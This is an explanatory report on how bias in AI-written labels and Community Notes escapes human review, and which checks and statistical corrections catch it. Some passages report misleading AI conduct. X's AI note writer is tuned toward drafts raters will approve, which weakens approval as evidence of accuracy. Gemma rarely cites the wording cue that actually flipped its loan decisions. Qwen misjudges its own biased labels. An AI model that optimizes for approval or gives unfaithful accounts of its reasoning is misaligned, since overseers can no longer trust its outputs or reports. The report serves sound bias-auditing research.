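Li and Bakker's study addresses bias more directly than the experiments above, because X estimates each rater's political leaning from past ratings. They report that the AI's notes received more positive ratings across the political spectrum. In one version of their analysis, the AI's advantage was 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning raters, but only 0.012 among right-leaning raters, too small to distinguish from zero.

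The ratings can't show why. The AI's notes may have leaned left, or right-leaning raters may have disagreed more often that the posts needed correcting. These raters may also have trusted the AI's sources less. The AI cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and relied much less on posts from X.

Raters could attach reasons to any rating below "helpful". They marked the AI's notes as argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), and as incorrect about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%). They more often said that the AI's notes were not needed (36.6% against 25.7%), in many cases because the AI had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. Raters therefore recognized that the AI tended to correct too much.

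#### Why approval is not the same as accuracy

All of these figures measure what raters approved. Nobody checked the notes in Li and Bakker's study against independently established facts. The rating system cannot detect an error or a slant that seems reasonable to people on both the left and the right. Some evidence suggests that approved notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared before AI programs could write notes.

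X's main AI writer also learns from its reviewers, through a model trained on what raters previously found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will approve each draft and discard drafts likely to fail. Once raters can see a note, another model can delete it after as few as three ratings if approval looks unlikely.

Selecting notes to please raters can improve the notes, since raters tend to reject opinionated language and poor sources. It also makes raters' approval weaker evidence of quality, because the notes they see have already passed that selection. The selection should make mistakes that raters usually notice rarer over time, but it does nothing to reduce those they usually miss.

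Much of the reviewing never happens. X effectively requires at least ten ratings before it displays a Community Note, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three quarters of notes written since September 2025, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. The system withholds such notes, which keeps both unreviewed mistakes and good corrections from the public. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims that the company NewsGuard examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

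In annotation projects, by contrast, a model's label often stands unless someone changes it. X moved somewhat closer to that arrangement when it launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), an AI now drafts a note when a contributor requests one, and people then rate the draft or suggest changes. The draft may anchor contributors, as suggested labels anchored Schroeder and colleagues' annotators. Miller and colleagues left Collaborative Notes out of their evaluation.

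## What does manual review miss, and which checks find it?

The reviewers in the experiments above missed errors in single items. A systematic bias is harder to find because it is a difference between items, and a reviewer usually reads one item at a time. A reviewer who caught every misquotation and misapplied rule could still approve a biased set of labels.

### Why reading one item at a time falls short

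One of the matched pairs in *Biases in the Blind Spot* is a loan application written in casual and formal English. In both versions, the applicant earns $197,930 and wants to borrow $73,937 for a vacation. Google's Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and called the vacation a "significant red flag". It approved the formal version, reasoning that the applicant's finances outweighed the same concern. Either decision is defensible, so someone who read only the rejection would find it sensible and wouldn't know that the model had approved the same loan in different words. Across all the applications in this test, formal wording raised Gemma's approval rate by 4.4 percentage points. The model cited tone in only 2.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

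Reviewers may also share the model's bias. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of short sentences that the language-learning company Duolingo labels for what they reveal about the speaker, such as gender or age. Language experts had labeled the sentences using one-line definitions. The team later wrote more detailed rules and gave them to a model, which found only 56% of the speakers the experts had labeled male and 46% of those labeled female. Most of the disagreement was over whether to infer a speaker's gender from the mention of a partner. Under the new rules, "My wife is smart" shows that the speaker is an adult, but not that the speaker is a man. A reviewer who assumes that anyone with a wife is a man would see no error in a model's labels based on the same assumption.

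### How many items does it take to detect a gap?

Even an unbiased reviewer who compared groups would usually have too few items. Suppose a model approves 50% of the items from one group and 46.3% of equally good items from another. The gap is 3.7 percentage points, the same size as the religion gap in Claude's loan decisions. If the two groups consist of different items, the number needed in each group is

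n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.4986 ÷ 0.001369, or about 2,860 items per group.

A sample of 200 items, the size of several in the meme project, would contain at most 100 from each group. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it varies from sample to sample, would then be

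√(0.4986 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.071

or 7.1 points. The true gap is only about half of that. A test on such a sample would detect the gap about 8% of the time, and only when chance had inflated it to about 14 points or more.

Matched pairs need far fewer items. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which only the first version is approved, and *b* the share in which only the second is. The number of pairs needed is approximately

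n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

If *a* is 6% and *b* is 2.3%, the gap is again 3.7 points, and the result is 7.85 × 0.083 ÷ 0.001369, or about 475 pairs. This is fewer than a comparison of separate groups would need, because both versions in a pair contain the same case, so differences between strong and weak applications cancel out instead of adding noise.

These flip rates are assumptions, and real ones may be higher. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, between 5% and 20% of pairs flipped. The p-value published for Claude's religion gap implies that about 14% flipped. Random flips increase *a* + *b* without changing the gap, so testing a less consistent model takes more pairs. A team that tests many cues also needs a stricter threshold, or some cues will look influential by chance. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 0.1%, which suits a test of about 50 cues.

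| Comparison (gap of 3.7 points) | Needed at the 5% threshold | Needed at the 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items, per group | 2,860 | 6,220 |
| Matched pairs, 8.3% flip | 475 | 1,035 |
| Matched pairs, 14% flip | 800 | 1,750 |
| Matched pairs, 20% flip | 1,150 | 2,500 |

### What the checks find and cost

A project can add several kinds of check to ordinary review. The last column of the next table shows whether any study described here measured how well each check finds or reduces bias between groups. "No" means the check is reasonable but unproven for this purpose.

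| Check | What it can find | Main cost | Tested against bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs on the project's own data | The effect of a chosen cue on the labels | Hundreds of edited items, each labeled twice | Yes |
| Judging before seeing the model's label | Errors that a suggestion might hide | Labeling from scratch | No |
| Choosing a label instead of approving one | Errors that a reviewer might approve out of habit | Slightly more work per item | No |
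| Comparing two conflicting outputs | Errors that only one model makes | A second model, and a person for each conflict | No |
| Reviewers who know the dialect or community | Misread expressions and references | Finding and paying the right people | No |
| Word-level explanations | Labels that depend on an identity word | Technical access to the model | Yes, on small models |
| A second model as checker | Errors that the second model doesn't share | Another model run per item | Partly, with poor results |

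### Matched pairs on the project's own data

A team can't learn from published audits how its model will label its posts, because the gaps vary with the model, the topic and the codebook. It can find out by changing one cue in each of a sample of its posts and labeling both versions with its usual prompt.

People should still check the edits. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used one language model to write the pairs and another to check whether an edit had changed more than the intended factor. After this check, the team discarded 42% of the factors it had planned to test. The checking model's ratings were within one point of people's in 80% of cases, so some faulty pairs probably remained. In one version of the published religion example, an applicant named Miguel Garcia belongs to a Hindu organization. This combination is rare and might affect a model for reasons other than religion.

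The team spent about $5,043 on computing for seven models and three tasks, or $97 for each of the 52 biases it found. For a new project with 1,000 items and 100 factors, it estimates that preparing the pairs would cost $80 to $200 and testing each model would cost $10 to $350. A team testing a single cue would pay much less, since 500 pairs require only 1,000 labels. These figures don't include staff time.

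The results were fairly stable when the team repeated the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. The team found a gender bias in every run and a preference for proficient English in four. No two runs showed biases in opposite directions.

Matched pairs can't reveal the effect of a cue that nobody thought to change. They are also harder to write for a dialect than for a name. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes one word, but rewriting a post in African American Language without changing its meaning or tone requires a fluent speaker.

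### Changing what reviewers see

Other checks still rely mainly on human reviewers but change how the reviewers see the model's output. All of them address the anchoring that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

#### Judging first

In the Duolingo project, annotators labeled each sentence before seeing a model's answer. The team used the model to decide which sentences to relabel, and in about two-thirds of those, the model's label differed from the old one. A senior expert then checked random samples and some of the remaining disagreements.

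This arrangement exposed both human and model errors. The original experts had rarely assigned a wrong label, but for most attributes they had missed many sentences that deserved one, often about half. The model caught some of these, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Annotators also noticed that the models made systematic errors by relying too much on single words. For example, they labeled speakers female because a sentence contained a feminine noun, and labeled them parents because it mentioned somebody's mom.

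Gao and colleagues did not compare this procedure with one in which annotators saw the model's answer first, so they could not measure how much anchoring it prevented. Schroeder and colleagues' results give good reason to expect a benefit. The main drawback is that people have to label every item in the sample from scratch. Duolingo had only one main annotator per language, so one person's habits could shape all the labels in that language.

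A team can also use independent labels to calculate the model's error rates for each group and to correct a study's results statistically, as the next section explains.

#### Choosing instead of approving

An option that takes less work is to show reviewers the model's suggestion without letting them simply approve it. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot-testing tool from Singapore's government technology agency. The tool highlights the relevant passages and displays a label suggested by a language model, but the reviewer must select a label from the full set of options. Agreeing then takes about as much effort as disagreeing, which could help with the problem Beck and colleagues found, where people rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection meant extra work.

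The evidence for the design is slight. Eight people used the tool for three weeks and reviewed about 40 outputs, and Tan and colleagues state that the pilot was not a controlled comparison. There is also some evidence against the design. Schroeder and colleagues let annotators choose freely from 20 labels, but a plain list of suggestions still moved their choices a long way toward GPT-4's. Choosing may stop people from clicking "approve" without reading, but a visible suggestion can still influence them.

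The tool uses the reviewers' labels to decide which models may score the remaining outputs automatically. A model qualifies if its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores across labels, is above 0.5. This threshold is low, since random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common labels. The reviewers had also seen a model's suggestion before choosing, which may make it easier for models to pass. Teams can set a higher threshold, and they could have people label the test items without suggestions.

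#### Comparing two conflicting outputs

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a method that avoids showing reviewers only one suggested label. Two models label each item, and the software accepts the label if they agree. If they disagree, a person decides after seeing the original item and both answers. A second pair of models and a second person do the same work separately, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. In experiments on content moderation, people made fewer errors when they saw arguments for both sides, which supports part of this idea.

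Yi tested the method on French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, where the task was to copy names, addresses and consulting hours from scanned pages. On one page with 380 entries to fill in, single models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. The full procedure reduced the error rate to 0.3%. The first two reviewers corrected 18% and 26% of the entries, and the final reviewer corrected 4%.

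When a model copies an address, the right answer is on the page, so these results are weak evidence of whether the method would catch a biased judgment. One of the remaining errors shows how a shared mistake gets through. The directory printed "Taibout" with a hyphen at a line break, and three of the four models read it as "Taitbout". In the first pair, both models made this mistake and the software accepted it. In the second, the models disagreed, but the reviewer chose "Taitbout". The two results then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the word. Yi thinks the models misread the hyphen as a faded letter. Another possibility is that they filled in a name from their training data, since Taitbout is a real street in Paris.

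The same would happen with a shared bias. If both models label a harmless post toxic because of its dialect, they agree, and no person checks the post. To find such errors, a team has to review some of the items the models agree on. Yi did this for 60 entries in a larger set and found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. A sample meant to detect bias should also include enough items from each group, and reviewers should label them without seeing the models' answer.

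#### Reviewers who know the dialect or community

Someone who speaks a dialect is more likely to recognize a friendly insult or a grammatical form that outsiders misread. Deas and colleagues had linguists who were all native speakers of African American Language read web pages, and the linguists found that a classifier had often mistaken lists of rappers' names for the dialect. But no study described here tested whether such reviewers catch more biased labels than other reviewers do.

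Two results suggest that reviewers with this knowledge still need a clear codebook. The same native speakers hardly agreed on which texts reinforced stereotypes. At Duolingo, the original annotators were native or proficient speakers, but their interpretations of the brief definitions varied by language. When the company relabeled sentences under the detailed rules, the new gender labels matched the old ones almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9), but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese (below 0.1). Reviewers also can't see a difference between groups if they read only one version of each post.

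### Word-level explanations

A model's written explanation may leave out the factor that determined its label. Word-level explanations avoid this problem because software calculates how much each word in the input contributed to the label, without relying on what the model writes. The simplest method, occlusion, removes one word at a time and measures how much the probability of the label changes. Gradient methods calculate from the model's internal numbers how sensitive the label is to a small change in each word.

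Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether these methods can find biased labels in hate speech detection. They used online comments that mention a race, gender or religion, and excluded those with slurs. For each comment, they compared two numbers:

reliance = the contribution score of the identity word with the largest effect

unfairness = the change in the probability of the chosen label when words for another group replace the identity words

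The second number comes from a matched-pair test, so the experiment shows whether a word-level score can predict the result of such a test. For race, scores from the best occlusion method had a correlation of 0.66 with unfairness in BERT, a small, older model the team had trained to detect hate speech. In Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the best methods reached only 0.32.

Some methods that tracked whether a word pushed the label up or down had correlations close to zero, while related methods that measured only the size of the effect did much better. A method's score on standard faithfulness tests didn't predict how well it found bias.

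#### Comparison with a model acting as judge

The team also asked language models whether Qwen3-4B had relied on bias or stereotypes in 4,000 labels for comments about race. A good judge should flag labels that change a lot when the group changes. The table compares two judges with a simple rule that flags the half of the labels that a gradient method scores highest.

| Method | Labels flagged as biased | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not flagged |
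|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge | 86 | 0.07 points | 2.59 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 399 | 4.42 points | 2.35 points |
| Word-level rule | 2,000 | 5.02 points | 0.09 points |

Qwen's judgments of its own labels were misleading, because the labels it flagged were much less affected by race than the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, did better but missed most of the affected labels. The word-level rule separated affected from unaffected labels almost completely. The comparison favors the rule somewhat, because the rule uses information from inside the model and a list of identity words, while the judges had only the text. Newer and larger judges might do better.

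#### Do word-level scores help people?

In a small test, six annotators looked at 48 comments with different word-level displays and rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. With the best display, which showed the size of each word's effect, the correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness was 0.43. With the display they found easiest to interpret, it was only 0.12. This suggests people can use such displays to find bias, and that a display that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily useful. But nobody rated the comments without a display, so the test doesn't show how much the displays helped.

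#### Where word-level scores don't work

Word-level scores were unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models. Swapping the identity words in a few hundred comments and directly measuring how each model's output changed worked better and usually took less computing. These matched pairs are therefore the better way to judge a model overall, if a team can run them. Word-level scores are more useful for finding particular labels that a person should recheck.

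These checks also need a list of identity words. An incomplete list may be enough, since a few pronouns such as "he" and "her" worked nearly as well as 222 words per gender. Dialect is harder because the cue may be spread over the grammar of a whole sentence. Wang and colleagues tested chat models with at most 8 billion parameters. They left out models that reason before answering, because the scores for those models fell mostly on the reasoning rather than the comment. Gradient methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their leading models.

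### Can a second model check the first?

A second model can also label the same items itself, and people then look only at disagreements. This works if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models wrongly say yes to the same item:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

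Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' false-positive rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the first model wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts and the second wrongly flags 5%. If ρ is 0, both flag 0.5% of harmless posts, and the first model disagrees with 90% of the second model's false positives, which exposes them. If ρ is 0.25, both flag 2.1% of harmless posts, and disagreement exposes only 57% of the second model's false positives.

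Gorbett and colleagues found the 0.25 average when 15 open models judged whether statements were true, including statements about the sentiment of film reviews. Both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false.

#### Does it help to use models from different developers?

Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, made little difference to the rate of shared errors. The team tested this with two kinds of classifier that read a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates mattered about as much as the similarity of their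 errors, so a less accurate checker from another developer can be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same developer.

Other studies found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same company or are both accurate. The link with accuracy suggests that better models may be less useful as checks on each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer, but it used only 46 questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

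#### Finding shared errors without correct labels

Checking whether models accept both a statement and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If a model agrees that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, one of those answers must be wrong. If two models accept both statements, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of shared errors on three datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes.

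An annotation team could ask the model separately whether a post breaks a rule and whether it complies with it. This is an easy test for careless or inconsistent labeling, but it would probably miss much of the bias that matters here. A model that consistently labels a dialect as toxic will answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and those answers are consistent with each other.

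#### Do models share social biases?

None of these studies of shared errors covered bias between social groups. The best evidence on that comes from audits of many models, which often found that the models were biased in the same direction. For example, every gender bias in *Biases in the Blind Spot* favored women, and Törnberg's 19 models all rated dialect texts as less professional. A second model with the same bias as the first will often approve its biased labels, but the audits don't show how often models err on the same items.

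Comparing labels with a second model's is more likely to help when the bias is specific to one developer's models, like the preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen. Qwen and a Western model might label posts about conflicts involving China differently, and a reviewer could examine those posts. The disagreement would not show whether one model was biased or both were, so the reviewer would still need to swap the countries in the posts and run each model again.

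## What do biased labels do to the studies and models built on them?

Finding a bias doesn't fix the labels, and a team that never checked won't know they are biased. The labels then have two main uses. Researchers count them to compare groups, places or periods, and engineers train smaller models on them.

### How label errors create a false difference

The share of a group's posts that a model labels toxic is

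measured share = true share × share of toxic posts caught + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

In the earlier example, 10% of the posts in each group are toxic and the model catches 80% of them, but its false-positive rate is 5% in group A and 14% in group B. The measured shares are therefore

group A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

group B: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 20.6%

A researcher who counted these labels would wrongly conclude that group B's posts are toxic 1.6 times as often as group A's. With the example's 100,000 posts, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 7.3 to 8.9 percentage points, so the gap would be statistically significant. Adding more posts would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

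Such errors can even reverse a real difference. If group B wrote no toxic posts, the model would still label 14% of the group's posts toxic, a higher share than in group A.

Equal error rates don't create a false difference, but they shrink real ones:

measured gap = true gap × (share caught − false-positive rate)

If the model had group A's error rates in both groups, a true gap of 4 points would look like 3, and a small study might miss it.

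Highly accurate labels can still cause these problems. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study whose labels were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Uncorrected labels give valid results only if their errors average to zero within every group the researcher compares.

### How often do conclusions change?

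Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens with real data. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as the manifestos of two parties or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label result on whether there was a significant difference or on its direction.

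| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall rate is half the sum of the other three columns, so hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally.

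The first column is the most relevant to bias. Random labels are unrelated to the groups being compared, so they rarely produce a false difference between them. GPT-4o's labels did so more than three times as often, which suggests that many of its errors were related to the groups. A model would make such errors if it reacted to a name in the text, as models did to Austrian party names.

Part of the 26.3% is more harmless, because tiny differences in labels can push a result across the 0.05 significance threshold. For example, human labels might give a p-value of 0.06 and almost identical model labels 0.04. Errors were most common near the threshold, although they remained frequent far from it. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. Real projects have to keep such texts, so their error rates could be higher. The study's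 averages cover all kinds of groups, so they don't show how often models create false differences between social groups. The models tested are also well behind the current best.

#### What reduced the errors?

Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced Llama's overall error rate by 13.6 percentage points, and going to 70 billion reduced it by another 5. Even highly accurate labels could mislead. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among human annotators also didn't predict which tasks were safe to give to models.

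Human labels did the most to reduce false findings. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would have found a false difference about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected model labels raised this to at least 30%. Statistical corrections lowered the rate again, in one case to the intended 5%, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

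The study also shows how easily someone could produce a false result on purpose. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their model and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

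### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Two methods from 2023 use a human-labeled sample to correct a model's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method their title names, and Egami and colleagues introduced design-based supervised learning. Both work even if the model's labels are badly biased. The simplest version is

corrected share = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

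where "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. The second term estimates the model's bias and removes it. Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen posts from each group in the example. Leaving out sampling error, they would find the following:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts the model missed | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless posts the model flagged | 45 | 126 |
| Average of human label − model label | −2.5 points | −10.6 points |
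| Model's average on all posts | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| Corrected share | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The false difference disappears only because each group has its own correction. If the researcher drew one sample from all 100,000 posts and applied the average correction of −3.3 points to both groups, the estimates would be 9.2% and 17.3%, still 8.1 points apart.

For the same reason, researchers can't safely borrow error rates from another group or study. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, measures the error rates first and then solves for the true share:

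true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false-positive rate)

Correcting with group B's own error rates gives the right answer, 10%, but correcting with group A's gives 20.8%, slightly worse than no correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also proves that this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

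#### Correcting a regression

Many studies relate labels to several characteristics at once, such as an author's age, party and gender. Design-based supervised learning handles this by giving every item a corrected label. Items outside the human sample keep their predicted label, and items in the sample get

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of being sampled

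Suppose the model's label serves as the prediction and each post has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled for a human check. If the model flagged a harmless post and a person changes the label from 1 to 0, the corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = −9. This number makes no sense for a single post, but the post also represents about nine others that nobody checked, so averages and regressions are still correct. The full method improves the predictions with a separate statistical model, which is trained on the human labels and uses the language model's label and other information about each item.

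### When does the correction work?

#### The sample has to be random

The researcher must know each item's chance of being sampled, and that chance must be above zero. The chances can differ, so the researcher can sample more heavily from a small group.

Checking only the posts the model flagged breaks this rule. In the example, it would remove the false positives but leave both groups at 8%, because nobody would see the toxic posts the model missed. If the model caught only 60% of the toxic posts in group B, the same check would create a new false difference, with 8% for group A and 6% for group B. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items in every group. The paper covers studies that use the label as a possible cause instead of an outcome, where missed cases can distort the result most. In such studies, the people who read the sample shouldn't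 know the outcome for each item.

A sample made up mainly of disagreements, like the one Gao and colleagues used to find mistakes in Duolingo's labels, has a similar problem. Its error rate would overstate the rate for the whole collection unless the researcher adjusted for how the sentences were chosen.

#### The human labels have to be sound

The correction replaces the model's average with an estimate of what people would have said, including their mistakes. If people also labeled 6% of group B's harmless posts toxic, the corrected share would be 15.4% instead of 10%.

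Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem with two coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. When the correction used the coders' majority vote, the estimated effect was at least 0.41 below the true value of 1. None of the 95% intervals from 1,000 simulations contained the true value.

They also used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to estimate how personal attacks were related to whether the writer was logged in. The target value, based on labels from a separate panel of crowd workers, was −1.42. The estimate was off by 0.39 with uncorrected classifier labels and by 0.33 with labels corrected using two coders' majority vote. When they used the panel's labels for part of the sample, the average error was about 0.01.

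Chew and Williams therefore suggest that an expert should decide the correct labels for a random part of the human-labeled sample. The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagree but must also review some where they agree, to catch mistakes that both coders share. The method can't remove the expert's own bias.

#### People have to label without seeing the model's answer

The correction depends on the differences between human and model labels, but people who see the model's answer tend to leave some of its errors in place. Suppose the reviewers in the example correct only half of the model's errors. The corrections would then be half as large as they should be, the estimates would be 11.3% for group A and 15.3% for group B, and half of the false gap between the groups would remain.

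In an extreme case, reviewers change none of the model's labels. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro sorted 60 errors by AI planning systems into three categories. Three people then separately checked and confirmed all 60 labels. The paper acknowledges that this does not measure independent agreement. The labels may well be right, but a researcher who used this review to correct an estimate would make no correction, however biased the model was.

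### What the correction costs in precision

A model can label 100,000 posts cheaply, but the precision of the corrected estimate depends mostly on the size of the human sample. When the model has labeled far more items than people have, the variance of the simple correction is approximately

variance = [m + f − (m − f)²] ÷ number of human labels

where *m* is the share of all posts that are toxic but missed, and *f* is the share that are harmless but flagged. For group B, the part in brackets is 0.02 + 0.126 − 0.106² = 0.135. For human labels alone, it would be 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The simple correction is therefore less precise in group B than ignoring the model altogether. In group A, where the model makes fewer errors, it is more precise (0.064).

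Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version that avoids this problem by adding a weight *w*:

corrected share = human average on the sample + w × (model's average on all other items − model's average on the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. It is about 0.62 in group A and 0.36 in group B. The next table compares the methods, the last three of which use 1,000 human labels per group.

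| Method | Average estimate of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 8.1 points | ±0.8 |
| Human labels only | 0 | ±2.6 |
| Simple correction | 0 | ±2.8 |
| Tuned correction | 0 | ±2.1 |

With the tuned correction, 1,000 human labels combined with the model's labels are as informative as about 1,860 human labels alone in group A, but only about 1,320 in group B, so the model helps least with the group it labels worst. The margins of error also help explain why corrected estimates miss many real differences, as Baumann and colleagues found. A study with a margin of 2.1 points would fail to detect a true gap of 2 points about half the time.

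Egami and colleagues found similar limits in real data. An older model, Flan-UL2, labeled 500 texts for toxicity with 56.6% accuracy, and the resulting estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 34.8 points. Correcting with 100 human labels removed this bias, but the typical error was still 4.9 points, hardly better than the 5.0 points from the human labels alone. On misinformation, where the model was 77.6% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error more, from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

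In theory, the tuned version is at least as precise as human labels alone, but the theory assumes large samples. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared correction methods at realistic sample sizes in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* and found a trade-off between bias and variance. Model labels are therefore most useful when they are fairly accurate in every group and people can label only a small sample.

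Researchers may also want to stop labeling as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals are then unreliable, because chance affects when the researchers stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid whenever the researchers stop, and uses the model's judgments to choose which items people label.

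### Training a classifier on machine labels

Statistical correction fixes an average but leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example, it shows that the model labeled about 1,060 too many of group B's posts toxic, but not which ones. An engineer who trains a smaller model on these posts still has all the wrong labels. Random errors would affect the new model less, because they follow no pattern it could learn. But if the errors occur mostly with one dialect, the dialect helps predict the label, and the new model can learn it as a sign of toxicity.

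*The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on machine labels with classifiers trained on human labels at detecting loaded wording in news sentences. The machine-labeled dataset, Anno-lexical, has 48,330 sentences, each labeled by a majority vote of three small open models. The team trained one copy of the small model RoBERTa on about 34,000 of these sentences and another on about 3,000 sentences that people had labeled.

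Both classifiers did about equally well on ordinary tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier trained on machine labels scored 0.66 on the first test set, and the one trained on human labels scored 0.68. That test favored the latter, because its training sentences came from the same dataset as the test. On a second test set, the classifier trained on machine labels did slightly better (0.21 against 0.17). On the first set, it also did better than the majority vote of the three models that supplied its labels (0.64), which suggests that training can average out some of the errors in machine labels.

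The team then changed details that shouldn't affect the label, as in a matched-pair test, and also added loaded words, which should change it.

| Change to the sentence | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different location | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Pronoun instead of a name | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| One minority replaced by another | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Loaded words added | 41.3% | 66.4% |

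The classifier trained on machine labels was better at detecting loaded words, but worse whenever the label should have stayed the same. In those cases, the gap was largest for minorities, where the classifier trained on machine labels failed 14.8% of the tests and the other failed 10.5%.

This suggests that machine labels can make a classifier more sensitive to identity words. But the two training sets also differed in size and source, and the team trained each classifier only once. A failure rate doesn't show whether the changes favored any group. Horych and colleagues also didn't run these tests on the three models that supplied the labels, so the extra sensitivity may not have come from them.

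The team had tried to prevent political bias by choosing equal numbers of "biased" and "neutral" sentences from each part of the political spectrum. This keeps the classifier from learning that one side uses loaded wording more often, but it can't correct wrong labels, because the final balancing relied on those labels. If the models labeled right-wing sentences as biased too often, the dataset would still contain equal numbers from each side, but more of the right-wing sentences would be mislabeled.

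### Training on machine explanations

Explanations give the new model much more text to learn from than labels do, and so more ways to pick up a bias. In *HateCOT*, which came before the meme project, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) also trained models on machine-written explanations of human labels, in their case for offensive text. They combined eight datasets, with 52,137 examples in all, and had GPT-3.5 explain each human label using the annotators' notes on whom a post targeted or why it was offensive.

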